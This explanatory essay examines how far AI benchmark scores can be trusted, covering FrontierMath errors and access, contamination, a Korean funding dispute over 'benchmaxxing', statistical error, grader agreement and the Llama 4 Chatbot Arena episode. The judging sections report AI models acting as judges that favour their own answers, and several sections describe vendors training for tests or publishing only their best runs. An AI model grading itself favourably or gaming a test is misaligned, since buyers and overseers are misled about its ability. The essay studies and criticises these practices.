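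FrontierMath also had errors in its problems, which nobody mentioned in this dispute. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this version repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. The benchmark now has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. Scores rose across the board after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed similar, so the old percentages were too low but comparisons between models were mostly sound.

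OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol from a test that Epoch ran in September 2026. Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which 41 are private. Epoch had kept 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI and removed only seven Tier 4 problems in the June update. Unless the terms have changed, a perfect score therefore includes at least 13 problems that OpenAI had never been given, and access to solutions cannot explain the correct answers to those problems.

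### How tests leak into training

Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers appear in the data a system learned from. The simplest form is a direct copy. If the support vendor posts its 200 tickets and answers on a public web page, a program that collects text for training may pick them up. Developers can search their data for exact copies and delete them, but that search misses paraphrases. If an employee reused the tickets in a training manual with new names and order numbers, the assistant could still learn the answers from it.

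A system with web access can also find an answer during the test. This isn't strictly contamination, because the answer was never in the training data, but it can affect the score in the same way. Web search isn't always improper. Epoch allows it on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The solution was legitimate, but the problem's author hadn't known of the preprint and had thought the problem was harder than it was.

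A vendor that knows the test's format can train for it without seeing any of the test tasks. For example, the vendor could buy thousands of practice tickets that resemble the test. The higher score is deserved if practice makes the assistant better at support in general. But if the assistant mainly learns that test tickets always contain one question and need a three-sentence answer, the score rises without any improvement that customers would notice.

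For tasks that a system has seen, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. Suppose a quarter of the 200 tickets were in the training data and the assistant gets 98% of those right. That is 49 of 50, which leaves 115 correct answers on the 150 unseen tickets, or about 77%. In general, if s is the share of tasks seen in training and m is the accuracy on them, then

accuracy on unseen tasks = (observed score − s × m) / (1 − s)

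| Share of tickets seen in training | Accuracy on unseen tickets behind an observed 82% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 66% |

The figures in the table hold if the assistant gets 98% of the seen tickets right and those tickets are as hard as the rest. Contamination of a quarter of the test adds only about five points to this assistant's score, because it would have answered most of the seen tickets correctly anyway. A weaker assistant that gets 40% of unseen tickets right would gain about 15 points and score about 55%. Contamination can therefore make a weak system look closer to a strong one than it is.

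Vendors are in the best position to report how much the training and test data overlap, since they have the training data. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only nine of 30 models came with a report on this overlap.

### Ways to detect contamination

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs in the answers that the assistant has seen the test. One method is to rewrite each of the 200 tickets with a different customer, product and order number, but keep the difficulty the same. If the assistant scores 82% on the originals and 74% on the rewritten tickets, memorization is a likely explanation for the gap. However, careless rewriting can make the tickets harder and produce a gap by itself. The comparison also can't detect whether the assistant has learned from paraphrases or practised the format, since both would help it equally on the two versions.

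Epoch's held-out problems allow a similar comparison without any rewriting. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, before the errors were corrected, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4 the result was reversed. The model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it did not. Neither difference is statistically significant.

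The year before, GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were held out, so there is no sign that access helped on Tier 4. The result for Tiers 1–3 is much less informative because, with only 53 held-out problems, a ten-point gap is compatible with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems with known solutions.

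Testers can also compare a model's results on tasks published before and after its training data ends. In a 2023 test described by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Few cases are this clear. New tasks may be harder than old ones, and the method only works if the vendor gives the true end date of its training data.

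Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have learned a solution. As solutions appear, Epoch plans to drop the affected problems when it compares newer models. This gives strong protection against memorised answers. However, in the first round GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none, so the benchmark can't yet distinguish between those four.

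A third approach is to prompt the model to reproduce the answers from memory, as OpenAI did with three models in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. A model that reproduces an answer was almost certainly trained on it, but might have solved the task anyway. Failing to elicit the answer is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since a different prompt might have succeeded.

### The dispute over South Korea's national AI project

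None of these methods is much use against training for a test format, and in 2026 that became a problem for South Korea's science ministry, which was funding four teams to build a domestic AI model and planned to eliminate one in August. Seo Hyo-bin reported for the news site iNews24 (2026) that benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. An index of nine tests from the ranking firm Artificial Analysis made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The ministry had the firm test the models, so no team graded itself.

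The startup Motif Technologies led the index with 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Five days later the ministry eliminated Motif, as Lee Gyu-lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (2026). The overall scores were close, at 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif, according to a column by Lee Seung-hyun (2026) for ZDNet Korea.

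By then the Korean press was discussing "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model's later training to raise benchmark scores instead of its general ability. Seo reported on 20 August that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached the teams in July with data and methods that could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. AfterQuery then announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model, and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Seo reported on 27 August that two of these benchmarks were among the nine tests in the index.

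Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through several steps. Lim said that a useful model has to be able to do such tasks, and that its scores naturally go up if it gets better at them. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (fitting the test so closely that the ability doesn't carry over to other tasks). People in the industry objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and cannot check how a company trained it.

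Either Lim's explanation or the accusation could account for a higher index score. But if the data improved the model generally, its scores should also have risen on agent tests that nobody had prepared it for. An industry source quoted by Seo asked for similar evidence, the model's performance before and after the collaboration. Motif's elimination doesn't show which account is right, because experts and users may have cared about things the index doesn't measure, such as Korean-language ability. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days, as Lee Gyu-lee reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

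The ministry is now reconsidering the rules for the next round, and companies among the three remaining teams want benchmarks to count for less. They may be right, but all three teams scored well below Motif on the index. Lee Seung-hyun, quoted in Seo's article of 1 September, would use foreign indices only as a pass mark or for 20% to 30% of the total. The index already counted for 25%, so the second option would change little. In the same article, Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University made the more useful suggestion of using many different benchmarks, since a good model should do well on all of them. That would at least make it harder to train for the test.

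### Public and private tests

Benchmark designers can limit leaks by restricting who sees the tasks, but every restriction also makes the test harder to check.

| Design | Who sees the tasks before the test | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Anyone can look for errors and repeat the test | Tasks and answers spread into training data |
| Semi-private | The vendor sees questions but not answers | The vendor has no answers to copy | The vendor can work out the answers or collect similar tasks |
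| Fully held-out | Only the evaluator and the task writers | A new system is unlikely to have met the tasks | Readers must trust the evaluator |

Even a fully held-out test may not stay held out. Most leading models run on their vendors' servers, so testing such a model even once sends the questions to its vendor. Whether they stay secret then depends on what the vendor stores and who is allowed to see it.

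Private tests also make a rise in score harder to interpret, as the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* explains. If a model's score jumps from 30% to 60%, the model may have begun to do much harder mathematics, or many of the problems may have been easier than their authors believed. People who cannot read the problems cannot judge which is more likely until the model is released and they can try it on problems of their own. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes. The errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected for about a year and a half, whereas several outside groups examined the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and published what they found.

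Vendors still have good reasons to pay for tests or write them. Hard tasks are expensive to produce, and a commenter on the FrontierMath post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. A support vendor has thousands of real tickets, while an outsider would have to invent them. The vendor may be unable to publish its tickets without exposing its customers, and keeping them private also makes them less likely to leak into other companies' training data.

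Vendors sometimes lose to competitors on benchmarks they built or paid for. A competitor's model ranked first on Google's own benchmark, Humanity's First Exam. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath when Epoch released it, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI had paid for that benchmark and was the only company with access to it. This access may have raised OpenAI's scores a little, but not enough to put it first.

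Epoch AI says on its website that OpenAI's exclusive access has reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. Epoch promises to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to offer all AI companies equal access. Its collection of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, already works this way. The problems are public, and any company can pay for the programs that check a solution.

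## How many tasks, runs and graders stand behind a score

Luck affects a score even when the tasks are sound and nobody has seen them early. Suppose staff write 200 tickets to test an assistant, and an employee marks its replies. The staff could have written slightly different tickets, the assistant could have answered some of them differently on another day, and another employee could have marked some replies differently.

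### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless testing would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Suppose the assistant would answer a share p of all the tickets in the pool correctly. Each ticket then adds 1 to the count of right answers with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). If the tickets are independent, their variances add up, so the count over n tickets has variance np(1 − p). The score is the count divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

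standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true accuracy, p, is unknown, so testers use the measured score in its place. For a score of 82% on 200 tickets, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 77% to 87%. If the vendor repeated the test many times with fresh tickets, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from staff-written tickets that are too easy.

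Because n is under a square root, the vendor needs four times as many tickets to halve the standard error. It would need almost 1,500 tickets to reduce the error to one point.

The difference between two scores measured on different tasks is less certain than either score. The assistant's lead over its previous version (82% against 79%, on different tickets) has a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.9²), or 4.0 points. Miller recommends giving both systems the same tasks and comparing them task by task, since a hard task then tends to lower both scores. If the two versions' results on the same tickets had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 2.8 points, but a three-point lead could still easily be luck. Under fairly favourable assumptions, Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true three-point lead four times out of five.

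The usual confidence interval can mislead on small tests because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. A small test may not have enough results for that. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals extended beyond the possible range of scores and others had zero width.

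The usual formula gives an interval of zero width whenever a system gets everything right, because p(1 − p) is then zero. Suppose 20 of the vendor's tickets are about refunds and the assistant gets them all right. The usual formula gives 100%, plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian methods, is 84% to 100%. For the full 200 tickets, the Wilson interval is 76% to 87%, almost the same as the usual formula gives. The choice of formula matters most for very small tests and for results that a vendor breaks down by topic.

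### Tickets from the same customer

Suppose the staff based their 200 tickets on 40 real customers, five tickets each. A customer who writes confusingly will probably do so in all five, so the assistant's mistakes come in groups and the tickets are not independent.

Let m be the number of tickets per customer and ρ the correlation between the assistant's results on two tickets from the same customer. The variance of one customer's total is the sum of m single-ticket variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a single-ticket variance. This sum is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent tickets. If m is 5 and ρ is 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, so the standard error is multiplied by √2.2, rising from 2.7 to 4.0 points, and the 95% interval widens to about 74% to 90%. The 200 tickets then provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

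In real benchmarks the effect ranges from small to very large. Miller measured it with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only about three questions per passage, the correction raised it from 0.46 to 0.51.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on problems made from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Tasks from the same software project have much less in common than variants of the same template.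 On SWE-bench Verified, scores varied by 7.1 points on 40 random tasks and by 9.0 points on 40 tasks from two projects.

A vendor that lengthens its test by rewording old tickets gets a smaller standard error from the simple formula but very little new information. Statistical corrections for clustering also become unreliable when there are only a few clusters. A test with tickets from a single customer gives no evidence of how much customers differ, so buyers should ask how many customers the tickets came from, as well as how many tickets the test used.

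### Variation between runs

The 2.7 points of error come partly from which tickets the staff wrote and partly from how the assistant happened to answer them that day. Suppose the assistant always gets 140 of the 200 tickets right, always gets 12 wrong, and gets each of the other 48 right half the time, for an average of 164 right answers. The choice of tickets contributes 2.1 points of error and the single run contributes 1.7. These errors are independent, so their squares add, and the total is √(2.1² + 1.7²), or 2.7 points.

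| Runs averaged | Error from the choice of tickets | Error from the runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2.1 points | 0 | 2.1 points |

Extra runs help, but they can't replace extra tickets. A vendor that ran its test ten times and treated the results as 2,000 independent answers would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points, less than half the true figure. Miller warns against this, and against lowering a model's temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words) just to make the runs agree. Lowering it changes the system under test and may turn a ticket that the assistant gets right half the time into one that it always gets wrong.

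Which error matters depends on the claim. If the vendor only wants to know whether the new version beats the old one on these 200 tickets, the choice of tickets adds no error, and enough runs will answer the question. A buyer's customers will send other tickets, so the buyer has to allow for error from both the choice of tickets and the variation between runs.

Runs vary more when a system works through many steps, because an early difference can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and that setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that variation between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted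 for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between set-ups combined. One run of such an agent is therefore weak evidence of its usual performance, and a vendor that publishes the best of several runs biases the score upward.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The error bars on its charts extend one standard error to each side, which makes them about half as wide as a 95% interval. Anthropic reported 65% on this test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55%, plus or minus 3. Both used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap, and variation between runs is unlikely to produce a ten-point difference. Epoch thinks the two tests used different settings.

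### Humanity's First Exam

An assistant that averages 82% over repeated runs might get the same 164 of 200 tickets right every time, or it might get each ticket right in 82% of runs. In the first case, a company could send the difficult kinds of ticket to a person, but in the second it would never know which replies to check.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The team wrote new questions and kept those that at least one model in a test panel got wrong at least once in four tries. It then wrote variants of each question with different names, layouts or details but the same logic. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the team dropped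 any question that fewer than three of them solved. After a further check for errors and ambiguity, 136 families of four questions remained, or 544 questions in all, of which 58% include an image.

Every model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated several scores.

| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| One try at one question is right | 96% to 98% |
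| Four tries at one question are all right | 94% to 98% |
| Four tries at each of a family's four questions are all right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 86% |
| At least one of those 16 tries is right | 100% |

The strict family score is deliberately harsh. Each question's score is the chance that four answers drawn from its six are all correct. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible draws avoid it, so the question gets a third of full marks. The family score is the product of its four question scores. Together, these steps can turn a small lead on single tries into a very large one. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 on the strict score.

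Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, and it doesn't mean that the models answer at random one time in seven. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% on four tries in a row, so it mostly failed the same questions every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The strict score therefore reflects both consistent failures and inconsistency between runs.

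The 86% also doesn't apply to everyday questions, because the team deliberately chose questions that models had got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, which makes the comparison between them fairer but doesn't make the questions typical. The 86% also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody tested whether people could answer 16 in a row. The people who tried the final set of original questions got 90.8% right, less than the best models' single-try scores.

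The strict score is the better guide for a buyer when one mistake spoils the whole job. If the assistant gets 82% of tickets right and its errors are independent, a customer who sends five tickets has a 37% chance of getting five right answers. If errors cluster by customer, more customers get five right answers, but more also get several wrong ones.

One AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded all the answers. Kelly and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers Gemini had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. Because the check covered only those answers, it could not find wrong answers that Gemini had passed. The invented vendor's review of its own answer sheet had the same gap.

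### What a single grader cannot reveal

When one employee marks all 200 replies, a high score could come from a lenient grader or a good assistant. Having the same employee mark them again would reveal slips and changes of mind, but not a misunderstanding of the refund policy, which would affect the marking both times.

Suppose a second employee marks the same replies, also passes 164 of them, and agrees with the first on 180, or 90%.

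| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 154 | 10 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 26 |

Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because both graders pass most replies. Two people who each passed 82% of replies at random would both pass 0.82², or 67.2%, and both fail 0.18², or 3.2%. They would agree on 70.5% of the replies without reading any. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the graders achieve:

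kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or 0.66. It depends strongly on how many replies pass. If each grader passed half of the replies and they still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. If each passed 95% with the same agreement, kappa would be slightly below zero, because the two would never fail the same reply. A vendor that reports only "90% agreement" could be in any of these situations.

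The score also depends on who grades the 20 disputed replies. If all of them are wrong, the assistant scored 77%, and if all are right, it scored 87%. This range matches the 95% interval for 200 independent tickets, but unlike that interval, it would not narrow with more tickets, since the graders would presumably dispute a tenth of those too.

A written marking rule would help by settling in advance how to grade, for example, a half-right reply. Blinding hides information that might sway graders, such as which system wrote a reply or what another grader decided. To hide who wrote each reply, the vendor could mix the assistant's replies with some by human support staff and remove the names. If graders still disagree about a reply, the vendor needs a way to reach a final verdict (adjudication), such as a discussion or a third grader.

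In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) checked the marks for a test of questions about pictures. Two people independently marked 400 conversations without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. They judged only whether the final answer meant the same as a reference answer, and partial answers counted as wrong under the marking rule. They agreed on 97.5% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.95, and settled the rest by discussion.

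Graders find it harder to agree when no reference answer exists. In *OPOR-Bench*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had AI models write reports on public reactions to disasters and other crises. After a practice round, three experts scored a sample of the reports blind on 15 aspects. The team measured the experts' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when graders' scores differ little compared with the differences between the reports. It was 0.88 for how well a report explained the causes of a crisis but only 0.62 for whether its suggestions were feasible. The experts had designed the scoring criteria, so graders who had only read them might agree less.

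Support replies resemble both cases, since two employees will probably agree on whether a reply gives the right refund deadline but less often on whether it would calm an angry customer. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that they are right, because both may work from the same outdated answer sheet. Kappa also doesn't provide the two error rates that a buyer would need to correct the score for misgrading. Estimating those rates requires comparing the employees' marks with more trustworthy ones.

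### AI models as graders

Vendors and researchers increasingly use AI models as judges because evaluations can produce more answers than people can mark. In September 2026, Teja and colleagues reported on 158,400 conversations by eleven open-weight models. Each model also marked every conversation, which produced 1.74 million verdicts.

This design separates three reasons for a high mark: the answers were good, the judge was lenient, or the judge favoured those answers in particular. Suppose the average judge passes 60% of a model's answers, and that model, as a judge, is five points more lenient than average. It should then pass about 65% of its own answers. If it passes 68%, the extra three points are self-preference. Teja and colleagues found self-preference in all eleven models, averaging 2.6 points. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, showed 12.9 points, and without it the average would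 be about 1.6.

In December 2025, Yu and colleagues called AI judges' preference for their own reports negligible. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score reports by five models, including the two judges, on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.03 points higher than the others, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 points lower.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points wide, so 0.03 points is 0.75% of its range, compared with 2.6% in the later study. A judge may also rate its own reports higher because they are better, and Yu and colleagues did not fully separate this from bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this criticism of early research on self-preference. One solution is to compare how a model and outside judges rank the same answer, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does for medical answers.

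Yu and colleagues' published averages allow a rough version of that comparison. GPT-4o rated its own reports 0.02 points below DeepSeek-V3's, while DeepSeek-V3 rated GPT-4o's reports 0.06 points below its own. Unbiased judges with similar standards would have produced the same gap. The 0.04-point difference between the two gaps suggests that the judges, taken together, had a tiny bias towards their own reports.

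The choice of judges probably explains most of what remains. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three, including a version of DeepSeek-V3, showed no clear bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on image tasks, but relatively little in GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues therefore seem to have picked two judges with unusually weak self-preference, while Teja and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the eight-billion-parameter Ministral-3-8B gained only 0.5 points.

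The tasks also differed, but the effect of that is less clear. Teja and colleagues found more favouritism even though they gave their judges a reference answer, which one might expect to limit it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found favouritism even when judges followed detailed written criteria, including those of the medical benchmark HealthBench, where it grew with the length of the answers.

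In both studies, differences in leniency between judges were much larger than self-preference. The strictest of the eleven judges passed 40% of all answers and the most lenient passed 72%. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same reports 0.40 points more than GPT-4o did, which is more than ten times its apparent preference for its own reports. Despite this small preference, DeepSeek-V3 was a poor judge of the parts of the reports about public opinion, where its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o.

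Using several judges reduces both problems. The majority verdict of the eleven models matched the human verdict on 96.0% of the 400 conversations, while the best single judge matched it on 92.5%. If the invented vendor replaced its employee as a grader with the model behind the assistant, a self-preference of 2.6 points would be about as large as the standard error on 200 tickets, and it would not shrink as the vendor added tickets. If a competitor used a different judge, the difference in leniency could easily be several times larger, so a buyer comparing the two scores should first find out whether the same judge marked both.

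## Which results and comparisons get published

A vendor can mislead buyers by running many tests and publishing only the best results, even if every ticket is fair and every mark is correct. The invented vendor's website gives one score, 82%. Readers can't tell from that score whether the vendor tried one set of instructions for the assistant or ten, or which other tests it ran and left out.

### The best of several tries

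Suppose the vendor writes ten equally good versions of the assistant's instructions, tests each on a separate set of 200 tickets, and publishes the highest score. Each score differs from the true accuracy by chance, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

To see how far above the truth that score will be, express each version's chance error in standard errors. These errors roughly follow a bell curve φ(x) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The largest of k independent errors is below x only if all k are, which has probability Φ(x)^k. The slope of that function, kΦ(x)^(k−1)φ(x), gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

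expected excess of the best score = standard error × ∫ x · kΦ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

For ten tries the integral is 1.54, so the best score is expected to be 1.54 × 2.7, or 4.2 points, above the true accuracy. A single test scores that high about 6% of the time, but at least one of ten does so nearly half the time. The vendor could expect to report 82% for an assistant whose true accuracy is about 78%.

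In practice, the vendor would probably give all ten versions the same tickets. An easy set of tickets would raise all ten scores without helping any one version win. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) models this by splitting each version's chance error into a part shared by all versions and a part specific to that version. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the specific part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors. The shared part averages zero whichever version wins, so the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

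| Equally good versions tried | Excess in standard errors, independent tries | Excess in points, independent tries | Excess in points, ρ = 0.5 | Excess in points, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

ρ is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen compared five variants of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks. With all the questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But leaderboards often rank models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, and for that average the correlation was only 0.46. One benchmark had 1,319 questions and the other had 14,042. The smaller one's score was therefore much noisier and caused 91% of the chance variation in the average. With ten tries and a standard error of 2.7 points, a correlation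 of 0.46 means an excess of 3.1 points, more than twice what 0.90 would suggest. When they redrew whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

Undisclosed testing of multiple versions matters most when a model's lead would otherwise be convincing, but few leads are convincing to begin with. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beat the model just below it. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to support the claim even if only one version had been tried. Of the other three claims, the one for the third-placed model would lose its support if its maker had tried as few as three versions.

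Testing the winner on 200 new tickets removes the bias, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. The vendor has to publish the new score whatever it is, since repeating the test until the result looks good would be selection again. Pooling the old and new tickets removes only part of the bias. With ten independent tries, the score on all 400 tickets would still be about two points too high.

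Picking the best version is also sensible engineering, because versions usually differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary as much as the chance errors do, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the best of ten will score about six points above the average version. On average, half of that lead reflects higher true accuracy. Buyers therefore get a better assistant than a random pick would give them, but it is about three points less accurate than advertised.

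### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-known dispute about undisclosed attempts concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time, excluding ties. LMArena, which ran the site and is now called Arena, let vendors test unreleased models there under anonymous labels.

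Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled votes on LMArena from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none. LMArena published scores only for models that became public, so a vendor could test many versions, release the one voters liked best and keep the other scores private.

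How much this raises a score is disputed, and Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates. The summary of their simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends entirely on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's analysis found that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation in which all the submissions were identical.

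LMArena's figure is about right for identical versions. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about six points on the site's scale, so the best score among 50 identical versions should be about 14 points too high. But vendors don't enter 50 identical models, and the larger estimates assume that voters also like some versions more than others.

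Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, entered both identical copies and different versions of Cohere's models on LMArena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the difference is ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but entering the same model twice and keeping the better score could have gained Cohere several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error and is probably at least partly real.

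LMArena sees nothing wrong with real gains, arguing that a good benchmark should help vendors find their best model. This defence is reasonable if readers take the score as a measure of what voters like and the vendor releases the version it tested.

The Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta entered on LMArena was different from the one it released. The entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to dig.watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed they would get the same model. They soon noticed that the released Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that voters had seen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons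 and added the released version to the site. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta denied a more serious accusation, that it had trained its models on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice president of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026). Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* covers the interview, in which LeCun criticized Meta's AI work in general. If LeCun's account is right, the published scores did not all come from one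 model that people could use. Fresh votes for the experimental Maverick could have corrected for luck in its score, but they would not have shown users how good the released version was.

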